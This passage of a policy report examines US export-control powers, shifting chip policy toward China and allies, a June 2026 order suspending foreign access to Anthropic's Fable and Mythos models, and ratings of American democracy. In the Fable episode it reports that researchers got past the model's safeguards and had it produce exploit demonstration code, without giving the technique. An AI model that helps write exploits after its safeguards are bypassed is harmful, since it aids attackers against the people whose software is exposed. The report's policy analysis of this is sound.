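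Davidson's other safeguard is to build superintelligence so that it refuses to help the United States dominate middle powers. He recognises that a permanent version would require Americans to hand an enormous amount of control to AI, and that outsiders could hardly verify it. A two-year commitment might be easier to accept. It would cover the period when AI might improve very quickly through better software alone, after which allied chips could become important again.

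### Could Taiwan or the Netherlands act alone?

Taiwan could do the most damage the fastest, since deliveries of new AI chips would largely stop within weeks if it halted exports. It has used chip exports for political purposes before. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip sales to South Africa, which was trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the restrictions within days, when South Africa offered to talk.

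Unlike South Africa, the United States could retaliate in ways that threatened Taiwan's survival, by stopping arms sales or declaring that it would not help against an invasion. TSMC also earns most of its revenue from American customers. A Taiwanese threat might be credible if Taiwan's government thought Washington had already abandoned it, but the government would then probably be more worried about Beijing.

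The Netherlands is in less military danger, but its leverage is slower and less precise. ASML's largest customer is TSMC, so to deprive American AI companies of chips, the Dutch government would have to restrict a Taiwanese company that also supplies Europe. ASML earned less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue in Europe, so European buyers could not make up for lost sales. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has called on Europe to decide for itself what it wants. He has also warned that leading companies may leave if they don't get enough support, according to van Gerven (2025), in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*.

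The Netherlands recently lost a similar contest with China. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government froze the assets of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, after the company began moving know-how to China. China then blocked exports of chips that Nexperia packaged there. The chips were cheap, but European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention.

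Schenk (2026) argues in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* that pooling export controls in the EU would spread the harm from retaliation, which now falls on the Netherlands alone. The Commission is preparing a mechanism, due in December 2026, to support member states that face coercion. A wider group that included Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be stronger still, because it could cut off supplies of both new chipmaking machines and new chips. But each member would be tempted to make a separate deal with Washington, and the members that could withhold the most from the United States also depend on it most for protection.

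A narrower refusal might be easier to sustain. In a July 2026 newspaper article, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed that ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. ASML could probably afford to lose one new customer, and TSMC would be unaffected. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, van Gerven (2026) replied that only international agreements could impose meaningful limits on AI. The proposal would let the Dutch act before such an agreement existed, but they would have to decide which American companies respected the rule of law. Washington could also treat even one refusal as an attack on its industry.

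## How much a president can change alone: chip controls and emergency powers

Allies have to judge how much a president could change without anyone else's agreement, whether they bargain with Washington or build their own compute to depend on it less. People who would rather spread compute, or hedge, treat US chip policy as the view of whoever is president, and on the law, at least, they are mostly right. Supporters of concentrating compute tend to treat it as the country's settled view, since most of Congress wants to keep the best chips from China.

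### The legal tools

| Tool | What triggers it | Who can block it | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule under the Export Control Reform Act | A judgement that national security or foreign policy calls for it | Congress, by passing a law; courts, on narrow grounds | The day it is published |
| Is-informed letter | A judgement that a product or customer carries a risk of a prohibited use | The same | On receipt |
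| Entity List | A finding that a company threatens national security or foreign policy interests | A committee of departments, then the same | On publication or soon after |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Congress, by a resolution the president can veto; courts, if an order exceeds the act | The same day |
| Defense Production Act | A finding that national defence requires it | Courts; Congress, by letting the act expire | Days |
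| Section 232 tariffs | A Commerce Department investigation finds that imports threaten national security | Courts, if officials skip the procedure; Congress, by passing a law | Up to a year at first, much faster afterwards |

The Export Control Reform Act matters most for chips, because a president can use it without declaring an emergency or getting a vote in Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires American agencies to publish a draft rule and consider public comments, and it lets courts strike down rules they find arbitrary. The export law's section on *Administrative procedure* (U.S. Code, 2024) exempts nearly everything the Commerce Department does under that law from both the comment process and the usual court review. The president must notify one committee in each house before amending the regulations and explain the reasons, but the section sets no waiting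 period and gives the committees no vote.

Companies can still sue on the grounds that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the statute allows, but it is much harder to show that officials had no power to act than that they used it badly. In March 2025 the State Department declared almost all control of trade across American borders to be a "foreign affairs function", which the 1946 act exempts. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected judges to decide for themselves whether that was correct. Their decision would hardly matter for chips, because Congress had already written an exemption into the export law.

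The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is broader. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, he can block, compel or prohibit imports and exports. After an earlier export statute lapsed in 2001, presidents used IEEPA to keep the entire export control system running for most of the next 17 years, renewing an emergency every year. If Congress narrowed the 2018 act, a president could try this again.

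In 2025 Donald Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Supreme Court ruled against him on 20 February 2026. *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports the majority's holding that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The government had argued that a president who could ban imports could also tax them, but the Court said tariffs "are different in kind, not degree". The ruling left the act's other powers in place, so a president can probably still use it to stop American chips from reaching an ally, even though he cannot use it to put a tariff on that ally's goods.

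Three of the six justices in the majority would also have required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions with such large economic effects. That is unlikely to help a foreign buyer of chips much, since IEEPA explicitly mentions prohibiting exports. There is a better argument against restricting model weights, because the act does not let a president restrict "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Whether published weights count as informational materials is unsettled.

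The tariff case also shows how long a court can take to stop a president who is breaking the law. Trump announced the first of these tariffs on 1 February 2025. Lower courts ruled against them but then paused their own rulings, so importers kept paying the tariffs for more than a year. Within three days of losing the case, Trump proclaimed replacements under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15 per cent for 150 days. His lawyers had earlier told a court that Section 122 had no "obvious application" to trade deficits.

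The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require American companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. To ration a product across the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet the need without serious disruption. In April 2020 the manufacturer 3M said that the White House had asked it to stop exporting medical masks to Canada and Latin America. The two sides settled within days and the exports continued. But a similar demand on Nvidia while AI chips are scarce could send an allied government's order to the back of the queue without any export control.

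Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 is the slowest tool to start. The Commerce Department has 270 days to investigate whether imports threaten national security, and the president then has 90 days to decide on a response. After that he can move quickly. In August 2018 Trump doubled the steel tariff on Turkey, a NATO ally, months after the original decision, and an appeals court upheld the increase three years later. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling did not affect Section 232, since its text refers to duties. Most chips bound for allied data centres never enter the United States, so a tariff affects those data centres less than it affects allies that sell chips to American data centres, such as Taiwan and South Korea.

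### Chip policy from January 2025 to November 2026

A president can have wide powers without using them erratically. The record since January 2025 is a fair test of how volatile policy is, because the technology, the rival and the stated aim have stayed much the same.

The Biden administration issued its worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in office. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares the rule's three tiers to first class, coach and no ticket. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. Most of the world, including Switzerland, Israel and Poland, faced caps, though companies there could qualify for higher caps by cutting supply ties with China and meeting security standards. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the text of the rule, also put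 the first export controls on model weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department dropped the rule with a press release. Agencies normally have to send a rule to both houses of Congress before it takes effect. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, did not issue a decision on how that requirement applied to the press release until a year later.

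The department did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. For the 18 months before that, the rule stayed in the regulations but was not enforced, and Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" about which parts still applied. When the department rescinded the rule, it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which matters a good deal to allies.

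Policy on sales to China changed faster. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened chip, to stay under the 2023 US export limits. In the week of 14 April 2025, Nvidia and AMD announced that they now needed licences to sell the H20 and similar chips to China, apparently because they had received is-informed letters (Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use.

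Three months later, officials said they would allow the sales after all, as part of a deal reached in trade talks with Beijing. A group of former officials and researchers called this a "strategic misstep", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). Nvidia said the H20 would not improve anyone's military and would win developers over to American technology. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said Huawei already had an equivalent chip. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) replied that the administration either was misleading Congress now or had misled it in April, when it imposed the controls.

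In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under Biden, pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licences and called the legal authority "murky" in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025).

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the next deal gave the government its cut through an import tariff. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, and in January the Commerce Department moved such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)). The new policy requires laboratory testing in the United States, and Trump used Section 232 to put a 25 per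 cent tariff on these chips when companies import them for re-export, as Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports. An H200 made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer therefore has to enter the United States first, which triggers the tariff.

The conditions on these licences, listed in the Federal Register, limit shipments of a product to China to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The seller must also certify that the orders will not use up factory capacity that American customers need. Neither condition protects an ally waiting for the same chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) interprets the decision as a sign of a broader willingness to replace exclusion with "managed access".

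But Washington did not fully control how many chips China would get. On the day the new policy came out, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that Trump's adviser David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

Between the H20 and H200 decisions, the Commerce Department also issued and then suspended a major extension of the Entity List. On 30 September 2025, it applied the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later, after a truce in the trade war, it suspended the extension for a year (Federal Register, 2025).

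The interim final rule of November 2026, on data centres that serve Chinese companies, went the other way. Advanced chips for these data centres need a licence once the companies get a total processing performance of more than 12 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them:

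12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A frontier training cluster has tens of thousands of chips. The rule therefore applies to Chinese customers long before they rent enough chips to train a leading model in one place, and operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites.

The rule took effect the day the government published it, and the public has until January to comment. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Washington can therefore change the terms on which owners in allied countries may lawfully use chips they have already installed, though the chips will keep running whatever it decides.

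Congress did not vote on any of these decisions, some of which suited allies and others Chinese buyers. Nobody planning a data centre in January 2025 could have predicted the rules in force by the end of 2026.

### The delayed Megaspeed listing

Saying that "one office" makes the executive branch's decisions may still be too simple. The clearest evidence is a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia chips.

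A Department of Justice (2026) statement, issued jointly with the Commerce Department on 17 November, gives the official timeline. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export control violations. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month American agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

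The statement does not explain why the Commerce Department left Megaspeed off the Entity List for another 17 months. Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list it "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. In June, his department had also decided to leave more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek, off the list.

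Ten days after Bessent's remarks, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. One of the seven is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips and says it will use every legal avenue to defend itself.

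Entity List decisions formally belong to a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate. Under its published procedures, a majority can add a company, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. With the Treasury taking part, the departments Bessent named would have had three of the five votes. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the result, which seems to have been enough to delay action.

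Responsibility for drafting a rule can also move out of the Commerce Department. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the remote-access rule in mid-November, its release (BIS, 2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is part of the president's own staff. A commerce secretary can apparently delay a decision that most of his colleagues want, but only until the White House bypasses him. A friendly official in one department therefore gives an ally only temporary protection.

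Pressure from outside the executive mattered. The listing followed press reports, anger from senators in both parties and an election that the president's party had just lost badly. None of these obliged the Commerce Department to act, but together they probably made waiting much more politically damaging.

### How much the lead depends on these decisions

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how two policies would change the compute lead. It measures the lead as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies. On the transactional path, Trump keeps licensing some chips to China and lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, his administration and Congress shut down smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences.

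| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China struggles to expand its chip output | Gap in 2030 if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

About half of the spread between 3x and 17x comes from American policy, and the rest depends on whether Chinese chipmaking succeeds. Inverting the ratios makes this easier to see. If American compute is the same in every case, Chinese companies would have 20 per cent as much on the transactional path if Chinese chipmaking fails and 33 per cent if it succeeds. Under strict enforcement, they would have 6 or 20 per cent. Changing American policy therefore moves the Chinese figure by 13 or 14 percentage points, as does success or failure in Chinese chipmaking.

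Policy may also affect how fast Chinese factories grow. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has long argued that tighter controls push China to replace American chips sooner, and The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* finds that the October 2022 controls have already promoted self-reliance. If China's chipmakers would succeed under strict enforcement but struggle without it, the gap in 2030 would be 5x under either policy, and Washington would have given up the revenue without widening the gap by that date.

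It would still have had a larger lead in the meantime, 12x rather than 7x in 2027. The larger lead could be decisive if AI systems become able to build their successors within a year or two, but it would matter much less if progress is gradual. Rhodium also expects Beijing to pursue self-reliance whatever Washington decides, which weakens Huang's objection. How well Chinese factories do depends partly on Dutch and Japanese machines, so allied governments also influence these numbers.

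A compute ratio does not translate directly into time. In 2026 a compute lead of about seven to one came with a lead of only several months in models. But the scenarios give a rough limit on how much a president could change the lead through export policy. The most permissive case leaves the United States with three times China's compute in 2030, so a few years of generous licensing would not put China ahead, but it could use up most of the margin that supporters want to use for safety. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly writes that the American advantage "is not self-executing" and will last only if policy preserves it.

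Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle, in which fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of people around Trump keep Washington from committing to either path. That would be hard on allies, who would have to plan for both.

### The chip bills in Congress

Several bills in Congress would take some of these decisions away from the president, but none had become law as of early December 2026.

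The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would treat sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries much like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before issuing a licence, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a resolution blocking it. Mast's committee approved the bill by a large majority in January 2026, soon after the H200 decision. The arms-sale procedure is a discouraging model because the president can veto a blocking resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale that way.

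The MATCH Act would limit presidential discretion in a different way, by preventing a president from exempting the Netherlands and Japan from the foreign direct product rule, as Biden did. Neither this bill nor the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on chips, has passed Congress.

The remote-access bill that the House passed in January 2026 has come closest, but it stalled in the Senate. Export law covers goods, software and technology, and renting time on a chip in Malaysia doesn't involve exporting the chip. The bill would let the government require licences for remote access. November's rule gets a similar result by controlling the sale of chips to data centres that rent them out. The executive has therefore done much of what the bill was meant to do, alone and in a few days, but the next commerce secretary could undo the rule just as quickly, which would not be possible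 with a statute.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again. Democrats will control both houses of the next one, and they have been more vocal than Republicans in criticizing chip sales to China. But a bill that restricts the president still needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

Even if all four bills passed, they would give allies little protection, because they are about China. They would constrain a president who wanted to sell chips to China, but would not limit a president's existing powers to cut off an ally such as Germany. One of them would also increase the pressure on the Netherlands and Japan.

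### What discretion is good for

One reason Congress gave presidents so much room is that a slow, public process for restricting chips would warn the people it was meant to stop. Chinese buyers used the year's delay in the Dutch controls to stock up on ASML's machines. If the Commerce Department had taken comments on the remote-access rule before it took effect, Chinese companies could have signed leases over the winter.

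Chips also change faster than Congress usually amends statutes. The October 2022 export thresholds left a gap, Nvidia designed new chips to fit it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security closed it a year later. A threshold set by Congress might have stayed in place much longer, or might have covered so many ordinary chips after a few years that companies ignored it.

Presidential discretion also makes mistakes easier to correct. The Diffusion Rule put Poland in a lower tier than Germany, dividing the European Union, and industry and allied governments objected. A new administration dropped the rule before most companies had spent much on complying. If Congress had passed the same scheme as a law, changing it would have required an amendment, and Poland might still be in the lower tier.

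These advantages are real, but they matter more in some cases than in others. Speed helps most when officials need to restrict exports, because a shipment cannot be recalled. Permission to sell can usually wait a few months with little harm to security, and holding a hearing before the H200 decision would have done none. The power to correct errors also depends on someone in office wanting to correct them. Four departments and agencies thought the treatment of Megaspeed was a mistake, but it still took months to change.

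The law does not distinguish the cases in which speed is most useful to Washington from the ones allies fear. Officials can use the same letter to stop a smuggler's shipment or a friendly government's on the day the letter arrives, and the 2018 act does not require them to give the friendly government any more notice.

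## June 2026: Washington cuts off foreign access to two frontier models

On 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in News Times (2026). A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. Earlier letters had stopped chips from going to China, but this one applied equally to China and to allies such as Japan and Canada.

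### Eighteen days

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours looking for ways around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

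Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way to bypass the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings on to the administration.

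Lutnick's order took effect immediately, and violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

Anthropic's staff negotiated with officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted more than 100 American companies and agencies, but only for Mythos. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

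| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anyone, worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 American institutions |
| From 1 July | Anyone, worldwide | American institutions, with talks continuing about other partners |

For the first two weeks, Americans lost as much access as foreigners did. From 26 June, Washington gave US institutions better access than foreign ones, but only to Mythos. The US institutions' foreign employees could use it too, but allied governments could not. Anthropic's 30 June announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), said the company was still working with the government to extend access to Glasswing's other partners, including the international ones.

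### A licence to use a running model

Until June, American export controls on AI had covered chips and the machines that make them. The Diffusion Rule, which Washington never enforced, also covered model weights. Fable's weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled, and foreign customers sent questions to the model and received its answers. Lutnick treated giving those customers access as an export.

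He relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

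Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and those opinions were still on its website. The House had passed its remote-access bill in January because members thought the department needed new authority. Fear of Chinese and Russian spies also does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a programmer in Toronto.

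In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still found the government's authority plausible, depending on what it was trying to control. Model weights fit the export rules best, but controlling them would affect only foreign employees with access to the file, not ordinary users. Dangerous answers, such as working attack code, might also fall under the rules, which cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

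Congress and the courts had little time to intervene. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an American software company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the statute. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with much less reason to rule on the order.

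He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, so his department presumably still thinks it has the power to impose one. But in November it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips by licensing the chips, which has a much firmer legal basis.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. In a fuller account, summarised by Rozenshtein, David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Anthropic refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Officials were also worried about Mythos because they thought Anthropic had given it to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South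 Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed minor, known flaws. It argued that no company can yet make a model impossible to misuse, so recalling every model with a flaw like this would stop nearly all new releases. It later tested eight less capable models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

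Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the administration to lift the restrictions. According to Anthropic, the government's own AI testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong both before and after the changes.

The government did gain from the cutoff. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

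### What allies lost and what they did

Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access and had no contractual remedy. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities. That is probably too strong for most users, since few banks or hospitals could have come to depend on a model in three days. The loss was greater for network defenders who wanted to find flaws before attackers did. The same order would have done far more damage if allies had been using the model for a year.

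The timing made the diplomatic effect much worse. The G7 summit began in Evian, France, three days later, and the European Union was about to join Pax Silica, an American supply-chain programme that offers partners access to AI. The European Commission said that emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder). *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier later challenged reporters to find a more trusted partner than Europe.

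Emmanuel Macron, the French president, thought it was good that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", as Newsday (2026) reported. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, likewise wanted to coordinate closely with Washington and wanted Europe to catch up.

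The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. But the "trusted partners" Lutnick exempted nine days later were American institutions. The original order did not exempt even Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards.

Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, blamed Anthropic rather than Washington, saying it had "pushed and forced" the administration to act by advertising how good its models were at finding vulnerabilities (The National (2026)). Amodei, whose plan for an entente depends on allies trusting one another, told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" (Axios' *New global order* (2026)). Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere wanted the G7 to produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the best, so that its members would have an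 alternative to American models that wasn't Chinese.

Allies therefore asked for access and promised to invest. Their leverage over chipmaking works too slowly to have helped in a dispute that lasted 18 days.

### A safety measure, a blunder or a warning

The order can reasonably be defended as a safety measure. Mythos was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a credible company had reported that Fable's safeguards didn't fully contain the same abilities. An official who believed this could hardly justify taking months to write a rule. Amodei himself had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models.

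But nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous. On paper, the order let an American criminal use Fable while shutting out British cyber defenders and some of the Anthropic engineers who could have fixed the problem. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict similarly capable models from other companies. Lutnick may have used a tool designed to keep things from foreigners simply because it was the fastest one he had.

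Clumsy administration explains more of what happened. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials had also worked with Anthropic on testing Fable before its release. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the order was meant to stop cyberattacks but hurt the people who defend against them. Semafor described the new oversight system as "being built on the fly".

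Whether or not Lutnick blundered, he showed that Washington can revoke its allies' access to American AI. His letter of 30 June lets him reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane found no defined criteria for doing so, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

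The best reply is that the controls lasted only 18 days. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Macron made much the same point at the summit. That risk restrains Washington even if allies have no compute of their own. However, the restraint works only after a cut-off has happened, and only if foreign customers can go elsewhere. The much larger American lead that supporters of concentrating compute want would leave those customers with fewer alternatives, so Washington would risk less by cutting them off.

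### Volatile policy, but weak evidence of backsliding

The episode is strong evidence that US policy is volatile. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called for "ensuring our allies are building on American technology". In June 2026, the same administration went from disclaiming any licensing of AI models to requiring a licence for two of them, and then dropped the requirement, all within 28 days. Ordinary contracts offered customers no protection, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order. Spencer Fane now advises companies to cover government shutdowns in their AI contracts and to make sure their suppliers have a substitute ready.

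Allies can learn much less from the episode about democratic backsliding. A president who fully respected the courts and Congress could have sent the same letter under a law Congress passed in 2018. Anthropic criticised the order publicly the same evening. A customer sued, members of Congress from both parties demanded explanations, journalists published parts of the letter, and the administration retreated within three weeks. Opponents were plainly free to object, though this doesn't prove that American institutions forced the retreat.

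Officials probably did not mean the June order as a punishment. Amazon's report gives a simpler explanation, and a government bent on revenge would probably not have settled so quickly. A punitive order would be more worrying, because using a safety power against a company for defying the president would fit the pattern of executive aggrandizement. Anthropic had already clashed with the government earlier in 2026, when it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by blacklisting it as a security risk. Trump had also called the company "radical left" and "woke", and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. The earlier blacklisting, which Anthropic was still fighting in court that June, is a better test of whether the executive punishes AI companies for refusing its demands.

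## Do American institutions still check the executive's use of AI?

The blacklisting was a dispute with one company, and it is easier to judge alongside the state of American democracy as a whole. Pew Research Center (2026) compared three sets of democracy ratings, and all three showed American democracy weakening over the past decade, with notable declines in 2025. How far it has weakened is much less certain.

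### How far the ratings have fallen

V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks specialists on each country to score features of its political system, such as press censorship or whether officials follow the rules. Usually at least five people score each feature, and V-Dem combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. On its liberal democracy index, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, about three times the next largest fall that year. Only 36 of some 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 followed a bigger one-year drop. In V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years.

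Freedom House, a Washington nonprofit, found a much smaller decline. Its analysts answer 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, each worth up to four points. *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives the United States 81 out of 100, down three points in a year and 12 in two decades, under presidents of both parties. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still rates the country "Free", with 32 of 40 points for political rights and 49 of 60 for civil liberties. Freedom House gave China 9 out of 100.

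Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, asks several hundred colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 by July 2026. The July figure is close to the experts' recent ratings for Poland and Mexico, and far below Canada's 88. Another survey in October 2026 also found that ratings had "partially rebounded" (Bright Line Watch, 2026).

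| Rating | Before Trump's second term | Latest score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy | 0.75 | 0.57 (end of 2025) | 24% |
| Freedom House | 84 | 81 (end of 2025) | 4% |
| Bright Line Watch experts | 67 | 60 (July 2026) | 10% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the scales differ. Freedom House asks about many things that a president can't easily change in a year, such as religious freedom and property rights, while V-Dem's liberal index gives heavy weight to limits on the executive. V-Dem recorded much of the decline in those limits, the rule of law and free expression. Its scores for voting rights and freedom of association hardly moved, and it rescores the conduct of elections only in election years.

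This damage weakens the case for concentrating AI compute in US-led allies, because the claim that democracies are safer custodians of AI depends on courts, legislatures and watchdogs that can stop a leader between elections.

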